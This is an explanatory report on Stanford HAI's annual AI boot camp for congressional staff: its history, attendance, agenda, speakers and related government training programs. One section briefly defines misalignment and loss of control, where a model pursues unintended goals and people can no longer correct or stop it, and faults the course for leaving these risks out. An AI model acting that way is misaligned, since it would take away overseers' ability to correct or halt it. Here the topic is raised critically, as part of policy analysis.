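# Stanford HAI's Congressional Boot Camp on AI

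## How the boot camp began and who attends

The Congressional Boot Camp on AI is a three-day course on artificial intelligence for staff of members and committees of the United States Congress. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has run it every August since 2022 on Stanford University's campus in California. Each year about 25 to 30 staffers from both parties and both chambers fly out from Washington, with Stanford paying for the trip. They attend lectures and panels, visit laboratories and receive a Stanford certificate.

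HAI opened in 2019 to bring Stanford's computer scientists together with its economists, lawyers, doctors and political scientists. Its first directors were Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labeled images, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost of the university. James Landay, who studies how people use computers, directs it now. HAI supports research, employs a policy team that deals with governments, and publishes the AI Index, an annual report on progress in the field. Russell Wald led the policy team when the boot camp started and is now HAI's executive director. In the welcome note to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for that year's participants, Landay, Li and Wald argue that lasting American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research.

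### Why Congress's staff need teaching

Congressional aides do most of the work that comes before members vote. An aide in a member's personal office follows a handful of subjects, meets people who want something from the member, drafts bills and amendments, and recommends positions. Committee aides work for the committee's majority or minority, prepare hearings and negotiate the text of legislation. HAI built its course for aides because, according to its *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they are typically the people who advise members, develop policy initiatives and move legislation along.

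Few of them specialize in AI. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported in October that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first by recruiting an AI fellow. Moran said that in every other office, someone handles AI questions alongside several other duties. According to Irwin, technical knowledge usually starts with committee staff, who brief the committee's members, and personal aides then adapt the briefings to their own member's priorities. The party that controls a chamber hires most of its committee staff, so a change in control also changes which party chooses many of Congress's few AI experts.

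The staffers' biographies in Stanford HAI's 2026 booklet fit this account. The aide who leads on AI for Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, also covers energy, the environment, agriculture, transportation and infrastructure. The aide who supports the AI work of Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, also handles space, banking, public safety, immigration and appropriations.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to write reports on technical questions for its committees, and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. Some members have since proposed reviving it. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, still prepares briefings for members and staff, but has been short of AI tools. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026), the Library asked in March 2026 for an extra $5.4 million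 to build a central AI platform, partly for the research service. The acting librarian, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee that both the Library and Congress would fall behind without one.

Congressional staffers' access to chatbots has depended on which chamber employs them. FedScoop obtained a notice in which the Senate's chief information officer approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for official use. Each Senate employee could have one free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT. House aides could use all three products and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, which relied on a nonprofit's reading of both chambers' internal rules in March 2026. By August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) described lawmakers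 and staffers using AI to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Staffers now need to understand AI both because they help write the rules for it and because some of them use it in their work.

### From cybersecurity to AI

Stanford's first course for congressional staff was about cybersecurity. From August 18 to 20, 2014, two dozen senior House and Senate aides came to the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center at Stanford, for the Congressional Cyber Boot Camp. The Hoover Institution (2014) named two organizers: Amy Zegart, a Hoover fellow who also co-directed Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), and Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity expert about to join Stanford from the National Research Council. In its 2022 booklet, Stanford HAI credits Wald as a third founder. Wald has worked in policy and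 government relations at Stanford for most of the time since the 2014 course.

The goal was modest. Wald told VentureBeat, a technology news site, in 2023 that an Intelligence Committee aide had said to one of the organizers that moving aides from a three to a five on a ten-point scale would be a service to the nation. Zegart and Lin also wanted the aides to leave with people they could call. CISAC described the purpose as giving staffers the knowledge and contacts to write better cybersecurity law.

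Much of the present format dates from that first August, when speakers came from several disciplines, executives sat on a panel, the aides role-played a cyber crisis, and the group toured Google's headquarters. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and John Hennessy, then Stanford's president, spoke in 2014 and were on the program again in 2026.

The cyber course returned in August 2015, still by invitation only, according to CISAC's announcement, *Congressional Staffers Headed to Stanford for Cybersecurity Training*. *Stanford Hosts Cyber Bootcamp for Congressional Staffers* (Bolkan, 2017) covers another session two years later. By about then the course had a waiting list, Zegart said in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style*.

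The boot camp first included AI in its title in late August 2019, when Lin ran the Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp with Andrew Grotto, a former CISAC fellow who had moved to the university's new Cyber Policy Center. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (2019), the sponsors were the Hoover Institution, the Cyber Policy Center and HAI, which was then only months old. Security still took up much of the time. Staffers played the managers of a fictional hospital deciding whether to pay a ransom to hackers, and in a "hack lab" they tried to break into webcams. A session on machine learning and the keynote dinner covered AI.

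This joint course explains why HAI has given different dates for the start of the boot camp. Stanford HAI (2023), an article published the week after the 2023 edition, dates HAI's launch of the boot camp to 2019, with 24 attendees. But HAI's booklet from a year earlier captions a photograph of the 2019 group as a Hoover Institution boot camp, and in 2026 HAI described its own course as being in its fifth year, which implies a 2022 start. The 2019 date has some basis, since HAI was a sponsor that year and Wald called the program the first one focused on AI. But 2022 was the first year HAI ran the course itself and devoted all of it to AI.

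The same article reports 76 participants "since the inaugural boot camp." That total must include 2019, since 24 people attended that year, 24 in 2022 and 28 in 2023. It leaves no participants for 2020 or 2021, so HAI evidently held no boot camp in those years.

The cover of the 2022 booklet gives the dates as August 8 to 11, but the sessions listed inside run only from August 8 to 10. HAI's event page, Stanford HAI (2022), gives both end dates. August 11 was probably the day the staffers flew home, since in 2024 and 2025 they also left the morning after the last session.

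### How HAI chooses participants

Staffers now apply to attend, and applications open in April. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), the page for applicants, invites mid- to senior-level aides with a keen interest in AI and technology policy. They must attend in person. HAI doesn't accept congressional fellows, who work in an office for a fixed term, because it wants to teach permanent staff. The rule is sensible, since HAI hopes its students will stay in Congress, but it could exclude the kind of specialist Moran is hiring for a fellowship.

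HAI tries to assemble a mixed group from the applicants. Wald told VentureBeat that the program seeks diversity of race, gender, party and chamber, and that it draws on personal offices as well as committees: "You don't want everyone coming from the Senate Intelligence Committee, right?" Wald personally wanted the program to be bipartisan and feared how partisan anger could affect decisions about such a powerful technology. Wald also refused to hold the course in Washington, because a sick child or a busy office would pull people out of the room there, and because flying to California shows commitment.

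House ethics rules require a private sponsor to name every House employee it is inviting and explain each choice. The employee must then ask the House Ethics Committee for approval at least 30 days before leaving. In its *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024), Stanford HAI gave the same reason for everyone on the list, which was that they had "jurisdictional oversight on artificial intelligence." That is a stretch if read strictly, since the invitees included a health policy adviser in a member's office and an aide to the appropriations subcommittee for transportation and housing. But the phrase is fair enough as Wald would read it, because AI now affects health care, labor and most other subjects that Congress handles.

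Applications for the 2023 boot camp, the first since the release of ChatGPT, rose 40 percent from the previous year, and HAI raised the number of places from 24 to 28, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp*. An applicant's chance of getting in still fell by roughly a sixth.

### How many attend

The most consistent attendance figures come from travel disclosures, the public filings staffers make after an outside sponsor pays for a trip. LegiStorm (2024), a company that tracks congressional staff, counted the names on the participant lists attached to those filings for the first three editions. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) lists only the House participants. For 2026, the best guide is HAI's booklet, which has biographies of 24 staffers. HAI printed it before the event, so it shows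 who was expected to attend.

| Edition | Staffers | Democratic / Republican | House / Senate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 8–11, 2022 | 24 | 13 / 11 | 18 / 8 among the 26 in the booklet | Disclosures; booklet for chambers |
| August 7–9, 2023 | 32 (28 by HAI's count) | 15 / 16, one unassigned | No split in the count | Disclosures |
| August 5–7, 2024 | 27 | 13 / 13, one unassigned | 16 / 11 | Disclosures; Senate figure by subtraction |
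| August 11–13, 2025 | 15 from the House | 5 / 5, plus 5 committee aides with no party given | 15 / not in the House list | House disclosure |
| August 10–12, 2026 | 24 expected | 11 / 10, plus 3 committee aides with no party given | 14 / 10 | Booklet |

HAI has kept the numbers of Democratic and Republican aides nearly equal every year, including 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers, and 2026, when Republicans did. House aides outnumber Senate aides wherever the figures allow a comparison. But the House has more than four times as many members, so a senator's office is still more likely than a representative's to send an aide.

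Sources differ slightly on how many staffers attended. For 2022, LegiStorm counts 24 and HAI's booklet has 26 biographies, while an undated Stanford University notice, *AI boot camp for policymakers*, gives 25 and probably refers to the same year. The gap is wider for 2023, at 28 against 32. Late withdrawals may explain part of these differences. In 2024, the House list shrank from 18 names before the trip to 16 afterward because one Republican and one Democratic office dropped out, so a count from the early list would be too high. (If LegiStorm used the longer House list, the Senate figure for 2024 in the table would be 9 instead of 11.) Withdrawals after HAI prepared the 2022 booklet could also explain why it has two more names than LegiStorm's count.

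The five editions have taught around 130 of the many thousands of staffers who work for Congress, assuming the Senate sent about ten people in 2025, the number it was due to send in 2026.

### Which offices send people

In 2024 the offices of House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries sent aides, and Jeffries's office sent someone again in 2025. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was preparing a series of forums to educate senators about AI, but the Washington Examiner reported that neither his office nor those of the senators working with him on AI had anyone on the boot camp's list. Bernie Sanders and Rick Scott, whose politics differ sharply, both sent aides that year.

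Organizations of like-minded members also take part. The Congressional Black Caucus did so in 2022, the Congressional Hispanic Caucus in 2025, and the Republican Study Committee and the Senate Republican Policy Committee in 2026. Participants from these groups can pass on what they learn to many others. The Senate policy committee's participant, for instance, writes a weekly update for other Senate staff.

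Staff from the House appropriations committee also attended in 2024, and staff from both chambers' appropriations committees, which write the annual spending bills, attended in 2026. The 2026 list also includes the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which employs a team of technology specialists but, as Irwin points out, cannot send bills to the House floor.

Many of the members of Congress who lead on AI sent aides in 2026. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, sent one, as he had in 2022. The aide's biography mentions work on a national AI framework centered on federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Sens. Ted Cruz, Maria Cantwell, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds also had aides on the 2026 participant list, as did Reps. Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs. Silicon Valley's representatives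 have regularly sent aides: Ro Khanna in 2022, Anna Eshoo in 2024 and Sam Liccardo in 2026.

Participants' ranks vary more than the call for mid- to senior-level staff suggests. House participants in 2025 ranged from a legislative aide to a chief of staff.

The larger change is in where participants work. Of the 26 staffers in the 2022 booklet, 12 worked for committees, including two from the House science committee and others from foreign affairs, homeland security, intelligence and commerce. In 2026 only 3 of 24 did, and 19 came from members' personal offices. Committee staff still attended in 2025, when three of the 15 House participants were from the science committee. But if technical knowledge in Congress does pass from committee staff to personal staff, the boot camp now teaches more of the people who would otherwise get that knowledge secondhand. Personal staff have the most to learn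 from three days of teaching, but they have less influence over the text that committees send to the floor.

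## What is taught and who teaches it

For 2026, HAI scheduled 15 classroom sessions, two laboratory visits, two keynote dinners and a closing fireside chat. In a typical one-hour session, two or three experts speak on one subject and a moderator, often from HAI's staff, leads the discussion. The second and third days open with a breakfast debrief, where HAI staff review the main ideas so far, preview the day and take questions. On Tuesday, the staffers were due to start at 8:45 a.m. and finish dinner at 7:30 p.m.

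Much of the discussion has been private. In its guidance for 2023 participants, Stanford HAI (2023) barred the press from the daytime panels and banned recordings. It also applied the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The exceptions were the business panel and the keynote dinner, which reporters could attend. HAI kept these rules in 2024. The 2025 event page has a section for watching recordings (Stanford HAI, 2025), so HAI has since relaxed at least the ban on recordings.

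### The 2026 program

The schedule in Stanford HAI's 2026 booklet starts on Monday, August 10, with what goes into AI and attempts to make it safe. Landay had the first hour, on "human-centered" AI. The argument is that good intentions are not enough, and that developers should involve social scientists, specialists such as doctors and lawyers, and affected communities early in a system's development. The session on data covers how developers obtain and clean it, who owns it, and how bias can enter through proxies, which are apparently neutral facts that stand in for a trait such as race. The next hour introduces compute, including chips, the energy they use and their importance in competition between countries. One of its speakers, the Stanford electrical engineer H.-S. Philip Wong, also advises the chipmaker TSMC as its chief scientist. The afternoon ends with sessions on risk and governance.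 At dinner Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, was to discuss whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive, and how policy could affect the outcome.

Tuesday mostly covers uses of AI. The health session covers the potential for faster diagnosis and new treatments, and the problems of staff shortages, poor evaluation of medical devices and unclear liability when something goes wrong. Its speakers were a radiologist, a professor of health law and the chief data scientist of Stanford's hospital system. Staffers then visit the Stanford Robotics Center for demonstrations and return for a panel on robots and self-driving vehicles. The education session covers the potential of personalized teaching, and the risks of compromising children's privacy and widening existing inequalities. Daniel Ho, a law professor, led an hour-long session on AI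 in government by himself. His research group, RegLab, has built machine learning projects with the Internal Revenue Service and other agencies, so he could draw on what happened when officials tried the technology.

The business panelists were Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction; Matt Perault, head of AI policy at another venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz; and Andy Song of Google DeepMind. HAI then scheduled Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, for the main keynote dinner with Li and Rice. Their subject was how to build an American AI "stack", meaning everything from the chips to the software that runs on them.

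On Wednesday the group was due to visit SLAC, a national laboratory beside the campus, and see where researchers develop materials and methods for physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. A session on AI in science was to follow, then sessions on the electricity needs of AI, national security, the law, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The national security session had 90 minutes, more than any other classroom session. Its speakers included Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy until 2023, and Zegart, who helped found the original cyber course. The law session was about how to apply statutes older than the internet to AI. Hennessy and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had the closing fireside chat.

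HAI organizes much of the course by policy area, which suits its students. Sen. Adam Schiff's adviser on energy and the environment and Rep. Michael Rulli's health aide were on the 2026 list, and each could expect at least one hour directly related to their job. But three speakers sharing an hour can't cover any of these subjects in depth.

### How the agenda has changed

HAI has taught the same five subjects in every edition and changed much of the rest. The table covers only sessions devoted to a subject, so a subject marked "No" may still have come up. A question mark means the session is unconfirmed for 2025.

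| Session | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, risk, work, health and education | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Business panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Basic concepts of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How foundation models work | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
| Governance | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Compute and chips | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
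| Robotics | No | No | Visit | ? | Visit and panel |
| AI agents | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy for AI | No | No | No | ? | Yes |
| AI in science | No | No | No | ? | Yes |
| Updating the law | No | No | No | ? | Yes |
| National security and intelligence | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Taiwan Strait simulation | No | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
| Disinformation and deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
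| Climate | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
| Digital addiction | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Arts and culture | Yes | No | No | ? | No |

The most surprising cut in 2026 was the technical introduction. From 2022 to 2025 Peter Norvig, co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave a first-day session on ideas such as neural networks and gradient descent, the method that gradually reduces a model's errors during training. For the first three years the computer scientist Percy Liang also explained what foundation models are, how developers build them and what unexpected effects they can have. In 2025 Norvig had 45 minutes for the basics and Landay had 30 for human-centered AI. Landay's time grew to an hour in 2026.

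HAI may have judged that staffers in 2026 no longer needed the lesson because they had probably used chatbots for years, but using a chatbot doesn't teach anyone how training works. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) gives the first edition's core theme as the need for policymakers to understand both what these technologies can do and how they work. The 2026 schedule is much stronger on what AI can do than on how it works.

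Some of the dropped subjects are still partly covered in other sessions. The old climate session covered both using AI against climate change and the emissions from AI's energy use. The 2026 energy session keeps only the second topic. Its speakers specialize in energy storage and the electric grid, whereas earlier panels included scientists who study the effects of environmental change. Riana Pfefferkorn, who taught the session on deepfakes from 2022 to 2024, moved to the law panel. HAI still studies digital addiction, through a research project on addictive media platforms that Wald is working on.

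The subject of the keynote dinner has changed more. In 2022 it was democracy in a world of disinformation and "digital authoritarianism", with Rice and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The 2023 and 2024 dinners were also about democracy. The 2026 subject was "The New American Industrial Era", with the head of Nvidia. Together with the new hours on chips, energy and robotics, this moves the course toward the physical and industrial side of AI and away from its effects on public debate. Washington's interests may explain the shift, and the booklet's welcome note emphasizes American leadership, but deepfakes were at least as relevant to lawmakers in 2026 as in 2024.

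### The Taiwan Strait simulation

In 2023 and 2024, the staffers spent three hours of their last day role-playing as the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on foreign and military policy. They had to respond to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, which separates Taiwan from China, in which the United States might use AI for national security.

The exercise began with a 90-minute block for a briefing and the first phase of play. A working lunch followed, lasting 30 minutes in 2023 and 15 minutes in 2024. A second 90-minute block covered the second phase and an "outbrief", or closing review. Neither year's syllabus describes the AI system, what changed between the phases or what options the players had.

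In 2023 three security specialists ran the simulation: Brad Boyd, who had directed work on AI for combat at the Defense Department; Oriana Skylar Mastro, an expert on the Chinese military; and Harold Trinkunas of CISAC. Four master's students facilitated, which suggests the staffers split into small groups. Mastro then stayed for a panel on China, so the players could ask her about the game. In 2024, according to the syllabus that Stanford HAI attached to its travel disclosure, Trinkunas led the simulation with Drew Spence of HAI and Jacob Ganz, who managed a war-gaming program at the Hoover Institution. A panel on intelligence and national security followed.

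It is unclear whether the simulation ran again in 2025. The course description in Stanford HAI's final syllabus for that year includes a three-hour National Security Council simulation, but HAI had used the same paragraph word for word in 2023 and 2024 and may just not have updated it. The simulation was off the schedule by 2026.

The teaching is weaker without the role-play. Role-play dates back to the cyber courses, and it was the part of the boot camp where staffers had to make decisions under pressure with incomplete information, but it took as much time as three ordinary sessions. The last day in 2026 had new hours on science, energy and law but no comparable exercise, so the two laboratory visits are the only practical elements left.

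### How the course treats AI risk

Every edition has included a one-hour session called "Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe and Robust AI", about whether a system works reliably where failure could kill someone. HAI's description uses driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft as examples. It lists biased inputs, constantly changing conditions and the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions among the problems developers face, and adds that developers must decide how much risk to accept in return for efficiency. This approach suits Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics professor who has been on the panel every year and whose early research led to a collision-avoidance program for aircraft.

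These are serious problems, and they apply to systems already on the road. But HAI wrote the description for August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and has barely changed it since. Much of the later debate about advanced AI concerns other dangers: misalignment, when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend; loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a system; and catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon. Developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities to find out how close these dangers are.

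None of this appears explicitly in any session description from 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2026, or in the 2025 descriptions of the sessions on risk, chips and agents. A few come near it:

- **Agents.** The description mentions "labor disruption, security vulnerabilities, and delegation of control". Its examples are booking travel and refilling prescriptions, so the question seems to be how much people should hand over. Whether they could take control back is a different question.
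- **Governance.** The 2026 description refers to institutes that help governments evaluate AI and to laws that put guardrails around the development of models. It does not specify what the institutes should look for. The 2023 version emphasized transparency, accountability and inclusivity, and the 2024 version transparency, copyright and privacy.
- **National security.** The 2026 session is mainly about espionage and how American intelligence agencies should adapt. HAI does not mention AI's possible use in making weapons of mass destruction.
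- **Disinformation.** The sessions held until 2024 did cover deliberate misuse, but of fake images and videos.

The Taiwan Strait simulation came closest to addressing a catastrophe, since using AI badly there could contribute to a war. But the danger in that scenario comes from a government's decision to use AI in a crisis, and nothing in the syllabus suggests that the simulation covered an AI system behaving in ways its operators did not want.

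Each session description is only a few sentences long, and speakers can go beyond it. HAI also reuses old text, and the 2026 booklet heads its Monday sessions "August 11", which was the Monday of the 2025 edition. Several people on the 2026 program know the missing subjects well. Rob Reich, on the governance panel, had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to evaluate advanced models. Andy Zhang, who moderated the session on agents, led the development of Cybench, a test of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Yejin Choi, on the national security panel, lists AI safety among her research interests. Staffers could have asked any of these speakers about loss of control, and one staffer, Sen. Josh Hawley's policy counsel, wrote in the booklet of a special interest in "AI alignment and control".

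So the speakers and audience probably discussed these dangers, but HAI left it to them to raise the subject. That is a gap in a course with separate hours for robotics, education and scientific discovery. Obernolte's aide, for example, was working on bills about regulating models. Staffers who do that kind of work need to know what a test for dangerous capabilities measures and how far to trust a reassuring result, but nothing on the schedule ensures that they will learn this.

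### Who teaches

Li and Brynjolfsson have taken part in all five editions, and Rice in all but the 2024 one. Ho taught the session on government in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and HAI scheduled it again for 2026. In each of the first three years, James Manyika, a senior Google executive, joined Li for a talk on the latest developments.

Other well-known speakers have come mainly from AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was on the business panel in 2022 and 2023. Michael Kratsios joined it in 2024. He had been the government's chief technology officer and was by then a managing director of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. A photograph in the 2026 booklet shows Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, with Li, Rice and Wald at the 2025 edition. With Huang due in 2026, HAI has attracted steadily more prominent executives.

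Most of the teaching nevertheless comes from Stanford. The table below counts each person once if the booklet's agenda names them as a speaker. It leaves out people who only moderated, and HAI staff who only welcomed the group, ran a debrief or collected feedback. It groups speakers by the first job listed with their session, ignoring advisory committee seats and posts they had not yet taken up. Former officials are people who had held a policy job in the executive branch or a seat on a high court.

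| Speakers | 2022 | 2026 (scheduled) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 27 | 34 |
| Industry | 5 | 4 |
| Civil society | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 39 |
| Former officials (already counted under Stanford) | 4 | 6 |

Stanford's share rose from 82 to 87 percent. The largest borderline case in 2022 is Norvig, who was both an HAI fellow and a director of research at Google. He counts here as Stanford because HAI listed his fellowship first.

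Only one 2026 speaker counts as civil society under this rule, although the welcome note promises "civil society pioneers". She is Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold the makers of AI systems accountable and was then a fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, about to join HAI. The one civil society speaker in 2022 was Kamal Sinclair of the Music Center in Los Angeles, who spoke in the session on the arts. Staffers therefore hear little from organizations that represent workers, consumers or people harmed by AI, or from groups that work full time on the dangers of advanced models.

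Besides the four industry speakers among the 39 in 2026, at least six of the 34 people in the Stanford row also have positions with technology or defense companies. Li is chief executive of World Labs, an AI company, and Hennessy chairs the board of Alphabet, which owns Google. Rice is a director of the software company C3.ai, and Zegart is a director of the defense contractor Kratos. Wong advises TSMC, and Sanmi Koyejo, one of the two speakers on risk, spends some time at Google. The booklet discloses all of these connections in the speakers' biographies.

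## Courses for other officials and other AI training for Congress

HAI has taught thousands of federal agency employees, far more people than have attended the boot camp. It developed their course, taught in one-hour online sessions, with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the General Services Administration (GSA). The course was separate from the boot camp, although some professors taught both.

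### Federal agencies

The first series began on October 6, 2022, two months after HAI's first boot camp. Stanford HAI's *AI Training for U.S. General Services Administration* lists five lunchtime webinars over two weeks. Norvig introduced the technology and Ho covered its uses in government, as both did at the boot camp. The other sessions were about privacy and ethics, human-centered design, and what can go wrong when managers bring AI into an organization.

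Congress made such training a legal requirement while the series was still running. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act*, usually called the AI Training Act, became law on October 17, 2022. It requires OMB to provide AI training at least once a year until October 2032 for civilian employees who manage programs, develop and test systems, handle contracts and logistics, or estimate costs. Agency heads can add other staff. The training must cover how AI works, including the science behind it, as well as its benefits to the government, its risks, ways to reduce those risks, and future trends. HAI's course for congressional staff no longer has a session on the science behind AI.

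HAI tailored its 2023 series to the act. According to GSA's *Artificial Intelligence Training Series for Federal Employees* (2023), anyone with a government email address could register for the six sessions, held between September 18 and 28. Much of the content came from the boot camp. Ho's session had the same title in both courses, and HAI reused its description of the session on risk almost unchanged, with the same gaps. The series left out the boot camp's laboratory visits, role-play and dinners.

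GSA's *AICoP FY23 Report* counts 4,842 federal employees who attended at least one session that year. On average they attended just under three of the six sessions, and the one on foundation models was the most popular. About a third of attendees had leadership roles. GSA also reports 83 percent satisfaction, but that figure doesn't measure how much attendees learned.

In 2024 GSA and OMB expanded the series to 21 sessions between September 4 and October 29, and divided it into tracks with three main teachers. HAI taught the technical track, Princeton University taught the leadership and policy track, and George Washington University's law school taught the track on buying AI. More than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organizations registered, according to GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024). HAI's track grew to eight sessions, with new material on training language models cheaply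 and on models that handle images as well as text. State and local employees could now join too.

Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025) puts enrollment in its 2024 course at more than 3,500 and calls that a record. GSA's figures contradict this, since 4,842 people attended in 2023. In an earlier post with the same title as its 2024 summary, GSA reported that registrations for the whole series had risen 41 percent to over 12,000. That implies about 8,500 registrations in 2023, when only HAI taught the series. HAI may have counted more narrowly in 2024. Otherwise, its audience shrank while the series grew, perhaps because employees could choose between three universities.

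The live Stanford series seems to have stopped after 2024, the latest edition linked from *Policymaker Education*, Stanford HAI's current list of programs. GSA's *Community of Practice* says the agency turned the 2024 sessions into e-learning modules. OPM, the government's personnel office, now offers downloadable modules called *2026 AI Training*, with file names dated August 2025. The act encourages live contact with experts but doesn't require it, so modules can satisfy the act.

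GSA has also started teaching more advanced material itself. GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems* describes a free course on AI agents that began in July 2026, with nine weekly sessions, assigned reading and quizzes. A GSA employee teaches the course, which requires some knowledge of software engineering. By October, the only upcoming event listed in GSA's *Events and training* was a hackathon.

Rep. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the AI Training Extension Act of 2025 in June 2025 to put GSA in charge of the required training and extend it to more employees. The bill's congress.wiki page shows no progress after the day she introduced it.

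### California and foreign governments

On December 6, 2024, 35 California policymakers traveled from Sacramento to Stanford for a one-day AI boot camp, the university's first for state legislative staff. HAI ran it with Ho's RegLab and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Some sessions shared topics with the congressional course, such as data and AI in government, but the organizers added California's schools and workforce. In SIEPR's *AI boot camp brings Sacramento policymakers to Stanford*, Ho points out that California had 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies and had enacted more than a dozen AI laws in its last legislative term. Given that record, an hour of teaching a state aide in 2024 was at least as likely to affect a law as an hour of teaching a congressional aide.

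HAI probably held the state boot camp only once. It still lists the event among its programs, but the photograph of it in its 2026 congressional booklet is from 2024. The California Council on Science and Technology, which advises the state government, has since started a more regular program. It planned to begin training legislative staff in fall 2025 and open a full academy in 2026. Omidyar Network's *Launching the Legislative Academy on AI to Support California Policymakers* calls this the first effort of its kind in Sacramento. HAI's earlier boot camp doesn't contradict this, because HAI took its students out of the city.

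HAI's main course for foreign officials was a one-day workshop in Siem Reap, Cambodia, in 2024 for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It grew out of a regional program that HAI and The Asia Foundation, a development nonprofit, had launched in November 2023 (The Asia Foundation, 2023). Cambodia's technology ministry co-hosted the workshop with them, according to ASEAN's *COSTI-85 Side Event* (2024). Two Stanford professors, Jeff Hancock and Sanmi Koyejo, taught delegates from the ten member states about bias, fairness, trust and governance. The delegates were also concerned about job losses, AI's energy use, and how to attract investment in data centers.

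Stanford HAI (2024) reports that after the workshop, ASEAN announced plans for a senior working group on AI governance. The workshop took place just before a meeting of the region's science ministers, so the delegates could use what they had learned almost immediately. But the timing alone doesn't show that the one-day workshop influenced the decision.

HAI lists no later ASEAN workshop, but it reaches officials abroad through a self-paced online course built with Stanford Online and Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. More than 1,700 people had enrolled by January 2025. A newer program, AI Leadership for Public Service, combines an online course with an in-person workshop and is open to government leaders worldwide. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds it.

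### Other courses and trips for congressional staff

Stanford was one of at least three universities teaching AI to Congress in the summer of 2024. On July 19, Johns Hopkins experts met with about 50 staffers in Washington to discuss AI in government, national security and ethics, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Nearly twice as many people attended as went to Stanford's boot camp, which was held outside Washington the next month.

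Princeton's sessions that May and June, for staff from Congress and federal agencies, centered on discussion. The university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) modeled them on "precepts", Princeton's small seminar classes. Participants had to commit to two afternoons at Princeton's Washington office, where they discussed case studies from areas such as health care and employment. CITP described the aim as "moving beyond familiar talking points". Its schedule for the June session, on generative AI, allotted 40 minutes to introductions and expert presentations and 80 minutes to discussion. Stanford's one-hour panels leave staffers much less time to test ideas against problems from their own work.

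Princeton repeated the format in a new round. Princeton CITP's *CITP Special Event* announced the first session for December 5, 2024, and Princeton CITP scheduled the second for January 9, 2025. Princeton SPIA's *The Princeton AI Dialogues* describes the precepts as part of a wider series that now includes briefings for Congress and work with the chief AI officers of federal agencies. Wald objected to teaching in Washington because staffers would get called away, a problem Princeton addresses by asking for only three hours at a time.

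The technology industry also runs trips for congressional staff. In May 2026 the ITI Institute flew a dozen staffers to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Its parent organization, the Information Technology Industry Council, lobbies for federal preemption of state AI laws, limits on developers' liability, and voluntary safety standards. According to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026), the staffers met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The staffers included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to Majority Whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force.

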